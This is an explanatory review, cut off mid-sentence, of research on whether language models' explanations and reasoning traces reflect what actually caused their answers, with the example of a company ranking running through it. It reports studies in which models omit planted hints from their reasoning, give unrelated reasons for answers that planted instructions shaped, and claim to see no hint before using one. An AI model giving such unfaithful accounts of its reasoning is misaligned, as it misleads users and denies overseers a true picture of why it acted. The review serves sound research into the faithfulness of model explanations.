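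In another version of the experiment, researchers asked the model to list the words behind its answer before editing them. Its edits then overlapped more with the evidence that human readers had marked, but they were no better at changing the answer. Averaged over all the published results, the edits succeeded 63% of the time with this extra step and 62% without it. For the three largest Qwen models on film reviews, the success rate fell by 7 to 11 percentage points. Asking a model to identify reasons first can therefore make its explanation look more sensible to people without making it more accurate about the model.

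### Whether the explanation helps someone predict the model

The most favourable results come from the prediction tests that Mayne and colleagues ran on 18 models. The tests used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, covering medical diagnosis, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five observer language models predicted each tested model's answer to the second case of a pair.

Every model's explanations helped the observers. With GPT-5.2, they were right 72.5% of the time without the explanation and 82.1% with it, so the explanation removed about 35% of their errors. This share of errors removed, the normalised gain, ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, another small open model. It was 28.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Among the small models, the larger ones generally did better, but there was no clear trend among the leading commercial ones.

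The gain was 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the observers' predictions worse. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers were wrong even with the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but their count includes cases where the observers would have been wrong anyway, so the explanation didn't cause every error.

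#### Whether general knowledge could account for the gain

When the researchers replaced a model's explanations with ones written by other models, 88% to 95% of the observers' gain remained, depending on the model family, so most of the benefit did not depend on the model explaining its own choices.

Part of the benefit also comes from correcting the observers' tendency to assume that a change in the case would change the answer. Without an explanation, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model had kept its answer. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. The explanations evidently add less for an observer that is already well informed. The two observers that predicted best without help gained about 5 percentage points, and the other three gained about 11 or 12.

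Freedman and Toni found similar evidence when they asked each model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive the difference on each attribute was, without making a choice or being told of one. The highest-scoring attribute matched the fitted driver 61.3% of the time, compared with 61.0% for the attribute the model named along with its choice. Models therefore showed no visible advantage in explaining a choice they had just made.

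General knowledge does not explain the rest of the gain, as one case shows. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet listed low pay, a junior post, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five observers predicted the model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

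Even this result doesn't require the model to observe its own processing. If GPT-5.2 has learned that new staff tend to leave, that belief could shape its answer and, separately, its explanation, so the two would agree. The experiment shows that self-explanations contain a little information specific to the model, but not how that information gets into them.

#### Measured influences and written reasons

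Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared the reasons a model writes with influences measured from outside the model. Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A separate program altered parts of each passage and recorded how the answer changed to identify the most influential sentence or word. The researchers put that finding into a fixed phrase, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5-mini, acting as the observer, then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage.

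The table gives the rise in the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points:

| Explanation shown to the observer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed phrase | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Measured influence, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's reason, written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
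| Model's reasoning, written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model writes a reason after the fact, and this kind of reason helped far less than the sentence reporting the measurements. Rewriting the measurements more fluently did not help, and the rewritten version was among the least useful.

Reasoning written before the answer helped observers most, but much of it was useful information about the passage. From one trace, the observer learned that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and so could tell that the model would decline to say when the office was founded. Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters as much as it improved predictions of Llama's own answers. Which kind of explanation helps most may depend on the task.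 For the Qwen 3 models that Mayne and colleagues tested, the explanation in the reply helped observers more than the reasoning trace, which was about five times as long.

### How explanations can be partly wrong and still useful

The same explanations can name the right driver 61% of the time and still remove a third of an observer's errors. Suppose an observer predicts 70% of a model's answers correctly without any explanation. In 60% of cases, the explanation names the main driver and raises accuracy to 85%. In the other 40%, it names the wrong factor and lowers accuracy to 65%. Overall, the observer is right 77% of the time, so the explanations remove 7 of the original 30 percentage points of error. That is a normalised gain of 23%, well inside the range that Mayne and colleagues found.

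The wrong explanations may do even less harm than this, because the factor they name often also influences the choice somewhat, or is correlated with the main factor, as revenue tends to be with market value.

The experiments also differ in how much they change the input. Kalyvas and colleagues let a model rewrite as many words as it needed, and the larger models usually managed to change their answers. Rastogi added a single sentence to the profile of a candidate the model had already turned down, and most answers did not change. A factor can influence a decision without being strong enough to reverse it alone, so explanations may be roughly right whether the rate of changed answers is low or high.

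Differences between the models probably matter less than they seem to. Larger models might give better reasons than the small, older ones Rastogi used, but among the commercial models that Mayne and colleagues tested, the more capable ones did not reliably give more informative explanations.

For the technology list, these results suggest that market capitalisation is a reasonable first guess about what influences the model's rankings in general. They give much less support to the claim that market capitalisation is why the model ranked TSMC ninth, since that is one position in one list and may have been a close call. The evidence is also indirect, because none of these experiments involved ranking from memory.

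The 61% is uncertain because the fitted driver is an estimate, so some of the mismatches could be the formula's mistakes rather than the model's. Researchers can remove that doubt by training a model to use weights they chose in advance and then asking it what those weights are.

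## Whether a model can report the causes of its own answers

If researchers draw those weights at random, a model can't use common sense to report them correctly. But even a correct report doesn't show how the model produced it.

### Introspection and privileged access

People are often confidently wrong about why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their own behaviour often guess at a plausible cause, much as an observer would.

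*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* quotes a definition by Comsa and Shanahan, who call a model's report about itself introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. A lucky guess doesn't meet this definition, because the model would have made it whatever the state was.

Many researchers also require privileged access, meaning the model has information about its own processing that an outside observer of the same text lacks. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, use hunger as an example. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say.

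A model can seem to have special access to its own workings when it doesn't. Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly report whether its temperature, or randomness setting, was high or low. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) found that a model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the setting was, and a low temperature when asked for a "factual" one. A different model that was given the same prompt and sentence estimated the temperature just as well. They therefore count a report as introspective only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with the same amount of computation or less.

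The explanation "by market capitalisation" is weak evidence of introspection even when it is true, because a stranger could infer it from the list. Stronger evidence would require the model to be right about something the list doesn't reveal, such as that TSMC and the company in eighth place were nearly tied, or that the model used fame to choose between them.

### What the model can still read when the user asks why

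A language model's network is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the activations for every token so far and passes them to the next layer. Attention heads within the layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. So when the model writes its reason for TSMC's rank, it can draw on both the words of the list and the activations the network computed for them, including those from just before it put TSMC ninth.

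The software usually caches the necessary part of these activations to avoid repeating work. If the cache is gone, the network recomputes them from the same text. With the same weights, the results differ only by small rounding errors.

An attention head in layer 20 can read only what the first 19 layers computed for earlier tokens. Anything the network computes in its last layer can affect which company it names next, but no head can read it when the network processes later tokens.

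Ordinary product behaviour can also disconnect the explanation from how the list was produced. If the product deletes the reasoning trace that the model wrote before the list, the network recomputes the list's activations on the next turn without the text that helped shape them. If the product sends the follow-up question to a different model, that model computes its own activations, which may have little to do with how the first model chose the order. In a long conversation, the software may shorten or summarise earlier turns, which can remove the list itself.

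Even if the link is intact, a model's activations might contain no information about its answers that another model's activations lack. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by training simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activations for the question or a different model's. Over all the questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. The researchers suspected that this was because the models mostly got the same questions right, which they did about 80% of the time on facts and 75% on mathematics. So they looked separately at questions that only one of the two models got right. On these, a model's own activations were about 5% better for questions of fact, but no better for mathematics.

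A model that ranks companies from memory relies on recalled facts, so it may well have some private information about its ranking. But in this experiment a separate classifier extracted the information, and the model did not have to state it.

A model can also fail to use information that is easy to find in its activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations for one of them and asked it which one. They tested snapshots from different stages of the model's training. In an early snapshot, a simple classifier identified the correct sentence 98.3% of the time, using only the activations at the point where the model gives its answer. The model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the same as chance. In the finished base model, the classifier scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

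The model's score also depended heavily on which layer the researchers altered. When they made the alteration a few layers further up, the finished model found the right sentence only 37.7% of the time. These alterations were four times the size of a typical activation, far cruder than anything that happens while a model ranks companies. So a model may have useful traces of how it produced a ranking and still give a reason that isn't based on them.

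### Teaching a model new preferences and asking for them

Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own replies, and each model predicted its own replies better than other models could. But a model might do this by computing the reply internally and then describing it, without any information about what caused it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report the causes.

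The researchers invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make. For example, Macbeth chose between flats and Thor chose between refrigerators. An agent's two options always differed on the same five attributes, which for flats included floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100 for each agent, one for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The agent always chose the option with the higher weighted sum of attributes.

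They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent. The training text included the options and the choices but never the weights. Afterwards, each model made 50 new choices for every agent, and the researchers fitted a formula to those choices to estimate the weights it was using. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

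Next, they asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without letting it state a choice. They used separate conversations so that the model couldn't infer the weights from its own choices. They asked ten times per agent and averaged the answers. As a check, they put the same questions to the original models, which had never seen the agents' choices.

The table gives the correlation between the weights that the models reported and the weights that fitted their choices:

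| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked about the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody taught, before the further training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody taught, after the further training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models did little or no better than chance, so general knowledge can't explain the 0.54 and 0.50. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since it means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54 squared). Some of the shortfall, though, must come from estimating each set of weights from only 50 choices.

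For the further training, the researchers gave each model the correct weights for half of the agents as examples of good answers, then tested it on the other half. They then swapped the halves, repeated the process, and averaged the results. The models therefore got better at reporting weights they had never seen written down. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found for people doing a similar task is about 0.80.

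The last two rows cover 100 new agents whose choices the models had not been trained on, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. For these, the models had to rely on what they had already learned about what such a person would prefer. Training on reports improved their accuracy here too, so it did more than help them repeat weights taught in the experiment.

This last result is weaker evidence of privileged access than the others, because a reader of *Les Misérables* could also guess that Valjean would care about price. The random weights rule out such guesses only for the invented preferences.

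The usual criteria for ranking companies are more like preferences a model already has than those Plunkett and colleagues instilled by fine-tuning. A model that weighed market value, revenue and fame consistently might be able to report those weights roughly, and might do so better after training on accurate reports. But every question in their study listed the attributes and asked for a number for each. A user who asks why TSMC is ninth lists no criteria and gets a sentence naming only one. The reported weights also describe how a model chooses in general, which may not explain a particular close decision.

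### Correct reports that do not depend on the cause

Plunkett and colleagues doubt whether their models were introspecting. Training a model on Macbeth's choices might make it favour low ceilings and, as a side effect, report that Macbeth likes them. The report would then be correct, but it would not be based on the weights the model used to choose.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, use the term "causal bypassing" for cases where an intervention, such as a round of training, makes a model report its changed state accurately by a route that doesn't depend on that state. Betley and colleagues had already raised this possibility about models that described themselves as risk-seeking after training on risky choices. A commenter on their post adds that people do this too, when they infer a reason from theory instead of observing one.

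A model could easily give a reason for a ranking that was not the actual cause. Suppose it was trained on thousands of articles that rank companies by market value and say so. From these it could learn to put valuable companies first and, separately, to write "by market capitalisation" when someone asks about a ranking of companies. That reason would often be true, but the model would give the same one if it had ranked TSMC where it did because the company is famous.

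#### Looking for a shared mechanism

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside models for a sign that the report and the choice have the same cause. In October 2026 they repeated the Macbeth experiment on Qwen3 models. Models of every size learned to make the choices, but only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the new weights accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report the reverse of the truth, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

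The 32-billion-parameter model learned to follow the intended weights before it could accurately report how it was choosing. At one point in training, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its own choices at only about 0.25. Later in the same run, after the model had seen more examples of choices but none of reports, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

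The researchers then removed the effects of the training one layer after another and found that the later version of the model stored the preferences five or six layers earlier than the version that reported badly. A further experiment supports the idea that location matters. A 14-billion-parameter model could not report its weights when training could change all 40 layers, but its reports became much more accurate when the researchers limited training to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. This fits the network's design, since later tokens and layers can use information only if earlier layers have already computed it.

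To test whether choosing and reporting share a cause, researchers trained 32 pairs of models on one character each. In each pair, both models chose well, but only one accurately reported the weights it used in choosing. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to each task, then measured how similar the two patterns were (1 means identical). The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the models on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover a given share of their behaviour.

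This is the best evidence so far that a model's report about its preferences can have the same source as its choices. But it applies only to averages. The two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score for a single model proves little. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model with accurate reports and a low score might be a "correct confabulator", meaning that its reports are right but come from a process unrelated to its choices.

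#### Changing the state to see whether the report follows

Also in October 2026, Tang, Kim and colleagues tested for bypass more directly in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained models to report very small facts about themselves, such as how active a particular neuron was when the model processed a particular word. A neuron's activity is a single number, so the researchers could change it while the model was running and check whether the report changed to match.

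After ordinary training on correct examples, the reports were highly accurate on new text. When the researchers replaced the neuron's value, most reports stopped tracking it. Accuracy fell to chance for neurons in the later layers and for words that weren't close to the question. The models had apparently learned to infer the neuron's usual value from the text. Reports on neurons in the early layers did better, with correlations as high as 0.86 when the word was close to the question.

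They then replaced the neuron's value with a random one in some training examples and rewarded the model for reporting the replacement. This removed most of the bypass and made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. The skill carried over to words in other positions but not to other neurons or layers, which needed separate training.

Tang and colleagues also trained only the part of the network that wrote the report, leaving its processing of the text unchanged. When they replaced a neuron's value, the reports didn't reflect the new value, even for neurons in the early layers. They conclude that models can't introspect on some of their natural signals unless training also changes how the network processes the text. Their main experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters, so larger models may differ. But if a model needs special training to report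 the value of one of its own neurons, there is little reason to assume that an ordinary chatbot can report a criterion whose effect on a ranking is spread over thousands of neurons.

### Planting a concept in the activations

Anthropic's researchers added a concept that was absent from the text to a model's activations, then asked the model whether it noticed anything. Morris and Plunkett considered this the only design they knew of that effectively ruled out causal bypassing, because training had given the model no reason to mention the concept.

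In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a method he called concept injection. He first found a pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, then added the pattern in some trials but not others. In each trial, he asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

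Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 correctly reported the injection in about 20% of the trials that had one, and almost never reported one when there was none. In one example with the capital-letters pattern, Opus 4.1 mentioned the injection immediately, so it was not inferring it from anything strange it had already written. It also described the thought as "overly intense", which Lindsey thinks may be an embellishment that the prompt encouraged, so even a correct report may contain invented detail.

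*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later found the effect elsewhere, with moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was in its usual role as an assistant, which suggests that the ability comes more from later training than from the initial training on general text. The paper also cites a study by Rivera and Africa, in which light further training raised detection to as much as 95.5% and naming of unfamiliar concepts to 71.2%. Models may therefore be capable of more than they show without such training.

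#### Whether models detect the injection or only that something is odd

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on large models whose weights are public. The models could often tell that something had happened without being able to tell what. When they guessed wrongly, they tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple. A user who asks why TSMC is ninth already assumes that something put it there and wants to know what, which is the part these models often got wrong.

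Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models were detecting an injection at all. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model that can detect only the second will still score well. Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt's wording pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials, even when the instructions explained the difference.

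Singh and colleagues found a similar flaw in another kind of test. Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model, then asked the model to predict the group of new sentences from examples. The model did well, but Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the raw input, before any layer had processed it, and it did as well or better. When they changed the groups so that a sentence's meaning no longer predicted its group, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the larger group.

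Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the full sense needs more than privileged access. A sentiment classifier also reads a network's activations, but nobody says it introspects. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large, and it would be right nearly every time without representing anything about itself. The researchers therefore want evidence that the model has a separate representation of its own states, and they think no behavioural test has yet provided it.

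This demand is stricter than necessary for someone who wants to know why a company is ranked ninth. An explanation that changed whenever the real cause of the ranking changed would be useful even if the network did not represent its own states in the way Singh and colleagues have in mind. They accept that weaker definitions exist and that their objection applies to the strong one. The gaslight result is also less damaging than it first appears, because a misleading prompt does put the network into an unusual state. The models detected that state but misidentified its cause. The researchers also could not test the Claude version that Lindsey used, which isn't available outside Anthropic.

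The objection about oddness is harder to answer, because an ordinary ranking contains no injection and may have nothing unusual about it. A model that can report only anomalies would have nothing to report when it ranked TSMC by fame in the normal way. Rubin and colleagues add that injections leave traces that are very easy to find. Even in untrained networks with random weights, a simple classifier located the altered sentence 21.5% of the time from a token 256 places after the end of the list, compared with 10.9% without an alteration. Finding such a trace doesn't show that a model can find subtler ones.

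It is also hard to tell, when a model gives reasons for a list it has already written, whether it is reporting its internal states or drawing conclusions from its own words. Some researchers therefore count as introspection only what a model can report before it has written anything. *Introspection in LLMs* argues that this confuses a problem of measurement with a limit on what introspection is. That seems right, but the measurement problem remains when a chatbot explains a list it has already written.

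### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Training on accurate reports helped GPT-4o explain its answers, but Plunkett and colleagues knew the correct explanations because they had chosen the weights. For an ordinary answer, nobody has a list of the true reasons to train on, so researchers have had to construct one from the model's own behaviour.

#### Using the most influential word as the correct answer

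Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, worked with two versions of Tulu 2, a model built on Meta's Llama 2. It judged whether tweets were positive or negative, whether one sentence followed from another, and which topic a news story belonged to. For every text, they hid one word at a time and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell:

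I(w) = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text with w hidden)

The correct explanation was the word that, when hidden, most weakened the model's answer. For example, if hiding "hate" in "I hate waking up early" most weakened the answer "negative", the model should name "hate".

They trained the model to give this explanation in three styles. It could name the word, rewrite the text with the word blacked out, or replace the word with one that would change the answer. An explanation passed the test if the answer changed when the researchers edited the text accordingly. The table gives the percentage that passed before and after training for the larger version, with 13 billion parameters:

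| Style of explanation | Tweets | Pairs of sentences | News stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the word | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Blacking out the word | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Replacing the word | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Seven of the nine scores rose, some by a lot, but most explanations still failed. One cause is the training material. For tweets, only about 30% of the constructed explanations that named or blacked out a word passed the test, probably because in many texts no single word decides the answer. Training the model to give correct classifications instead of explanations improved the scores little or not at all, so the gains came from the explanations.

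How far the improvements carried over to new tasks depended on the style. A model that had learned to name the decisive word in tweets also improved by 7.2 percentage points on pairs of sentences and 4.4 on news stories. The other two styles did not transfer reliably. But within a task, training in one style tended to help with the others, even though naming a word that supports an answer looks quite different from rewriting the text to overturn it.

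#### Rewarding explanations that name what changed the answer

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, from July 2026, used whole explanations in ordinary language and trained models on the rule that an explanation should mention added text if and only if it changed the answer. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that he stayed to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" leads the model to say instead that he wanted to take credit, its explanation should mention the secrecy.

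Some of the insertions were neutral words like this one. Others were hints, such as a remark that the user's teacher believes the answer is A. The researchers made sure half of the insertions changed the answer and half did not, so a model couldn't score well by always or never mentioning them.

Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B in two ways. In the first, each model learned to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed its answer. In the second, reinforcement learning, each model wrote many explanations and was rewarded for each one that treated the insertion correctly.

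The score was the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the model said so. The yes-or-no training raised Llama's score for neutral words from about zero to 0.537. But when the trained models explained their answers in their own words, they usually failed to mention the insertions they could now identify. Rewarding the explanations themselves brought their score to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. If the errors are evenly divided, a score of 0.536 means that an explanation treats the insertion correctly about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

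For hints, the paper reports scores of 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen under both training methods. Two methods are unlikely to produce identical scores in both models, so one pair may be a copying error, and the results for neutral words are safer to rely on.

The improvement carried over to question sets the models hadn't trained on, but hardly at all from one kind of insertion to the other. A model can evidently learn to report that an odd adverb changed its answer without learning to report that the teacher's opinion did. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training only on neutral words. Training on hints didn't help it with neutral words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

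The reward calculation also had a flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. They recorded only once, before training began, which insertions affected the model's answers. Training may then have changed those answers, so some later rewards may have been for explanations that were no longer accurate. Part of the improvement could come from the model's answers shifting to fit the old records.

A developer could apply the same method to rankings by changing the market values in a supplied table, checking whether the order changed, and rewarding the model for naming market value only if it did. When the model ranks from memory, the developer has no figure to edit and so no simple way to calculate the reward. The poor transfer from adverbs to hints also gives little reason to expect that training on tables would be enough for rankings from memory.

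## Whether reasoning written before the answer explains it better

A model writes its reasoning trace before the ranking, so the trace can influence the order. For example, if the trace concludes that eight companies are worth more than TSMC, the model can use that conclusion when it writes the ninth name. A reason written after the ranking can't have influenced the order, however well the model has learned to explain itself.

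Reasoning written before an answer still may not have caused it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from a prompt to an answer. The prompt can shape the reasoning, which then shapes the answer, or it can determine the answer directly while the reasoning has no effect. For example, a model might give the same list of technology companies whatever its reasoning contained.

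Even a trace that shapes the answer may omit something else that influenced it. For example, the model might compare market values in its trace but also favour whichever company the prompt names first, without mentioning the order. Researchers test whether a trace affects the answer by altering it or cutting it short, and they test for omissions by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it.

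### Cutting the trace short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question. The researchers cut the reasoning off before the first sentence and after each sentence, and asked for an answer each time. If the model gave its final answer even with no reasoning, the reasoning had probably not changed the answer.

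The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one question, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% and let it continue, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer to that question clearly depended on the written reasoning.

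To score each set of questions, let m(k) be the share of answers that match the final one when the model sees only the first k sentences. The score is roughly the average of 1 − m(k) over all the cuts, so 0 means that cutting the reasoning never changed the answer. The table shows four of the eight sets:

| Questions | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake added | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
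|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra but less than 10% of the time on easy science. Larger models generally depended on their reasoning less, perhaps because they could answer without it. Naming the big technology companies is easy for a current model, so its reasoning may affect that list less than it would affect the answer to a hard calculation. But these rates come from a 2023 model that wrote a few sentences of reasoning, while Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found median lengths of 827 to 3,818 tokens across 12 newer models.

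Lanham and colleagues also tested two other ways the reasoning could mislead. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that the extra text doesn't help merely by giving the network more room to compute. Paraphrasing the reasoning left performance about the same, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording.

They point out that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful. A model could order the companies by market value straight away and then correctly report this in its trace. Cutting that trace short wouldn't change the list, so the test couldn't distinguish it from a trace that gave an invented reason.

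### Changing the trace behind a list

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for subjective lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century or the five most famous beverage companies. They chose 50 requests where one name, such as Einstein or Coca-Cola, appeared in over 99% of the lists. They then began the model's reasoning trace with an instruction to leave that name out, and let the model continue as if it had written the instruction itself.

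The planted sentence gave either a mild reason (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name) or an extreme one (Einstein was human and the model hated humans). The researchers then asked the model why Einstein's name was missing and counted how often it disclosed the planted reason.

| Model | Name still listed, mild reason | Name still listed, extreme reason | Admitted the mild reason | Admitted the extreme reason |
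|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The trace can therefore change who appears on a list, even removing a name the model would almost always have included. But the planted sentence was an order to omit someone, so the result doesn't show that the ordinary trace put Einstein on the list. The model might have named him without any reasoning.

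The replies about the missing name show that later explanations can be unreliable even when a trace exists. Models often gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting a range of fields. One model that did give the real reason mentioned an instruction in its private "think" section, so in that case, at least, the model could still read the trace.

Some of the low rates may be too low because of how they were measured. Hao and colleagues report as many follow-up questions as altered lists (30,000), so they seem to have asked why Einstein was missing even when he wasn't. If so, DeepSeek-R1 may have admitted the mild reason in up to 63% of the cases where it left him out (35.3 out of 56.4). The same correction raises its rate for the extreme reason only to about 7%.

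### Planting a hint and looking for it in the trace

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They changed prompts to push models towards particular answers, for instance by arranging worked examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention these changes.

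*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this on two models trained to reason at length. According to Young, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases where a model wrote that it saw no hints in a question and then used one.

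Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 exam questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. One presented that answer as endorsed by a Stanford professor, another as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and others as the contents of an answer key. He counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hint's answer, which happened 10,276 times.

Claude Sonnet 4, as judge, found that the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to size. Models acknowledged hints about unauthorised access to the answers 79.4% of the time, about the professor's opinion 53.9%, and about their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%. A user who writes "I'd have thought TSMC was in the top three" applies social pressure much like the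 professor's opinion, which the traces often didn't acknowledge.

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's other method searched for telltale words first and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models. It gave rates of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor's opinion. The judge's test was whether the answer depended on the hint, but a trace could pass the word search by mentioning the professor, even if it then presented the answer as worked out independently. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

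DeepSeek-R1's 74.8%, nearly twice the 2025 figure, is therefore weak evidence that traces have become more honest. Young's hints were also more explicit, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Chance adds some error too. Only about 11% of answers changed after the claim about an earlier answer, and some of those may have changed for unrelated reasons, in which case there was no influence to report.

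By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are short and have little room for it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to check option C first, and the trace might then give the calculation that followed but leave out the hint. The trace would be incomplete, but the calculation would still be a real cause of the answer. For someone asking why TSMC is ninth, the omission is serious only if the missing factor put TSMC there.

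Training can reduce both kinds of failure. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), one model wrote a reasoning trace, other models tried to continue from part of it to an answer, and the first model was rewarded when they could follow its reasoning. Its traces then did better on tests that used hints, cut the trace or inserted mistakes, and its accuracy also improved. However, the study used reasoning problems with right answers, which a subjective ranking doesn't have.

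### Influences that nobody planted

A planted hint is artificial, and the researcher has to know in advance what to look for. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches for influences automatically. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on three yes-or-no decisions: whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student.

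The program works in four steps:

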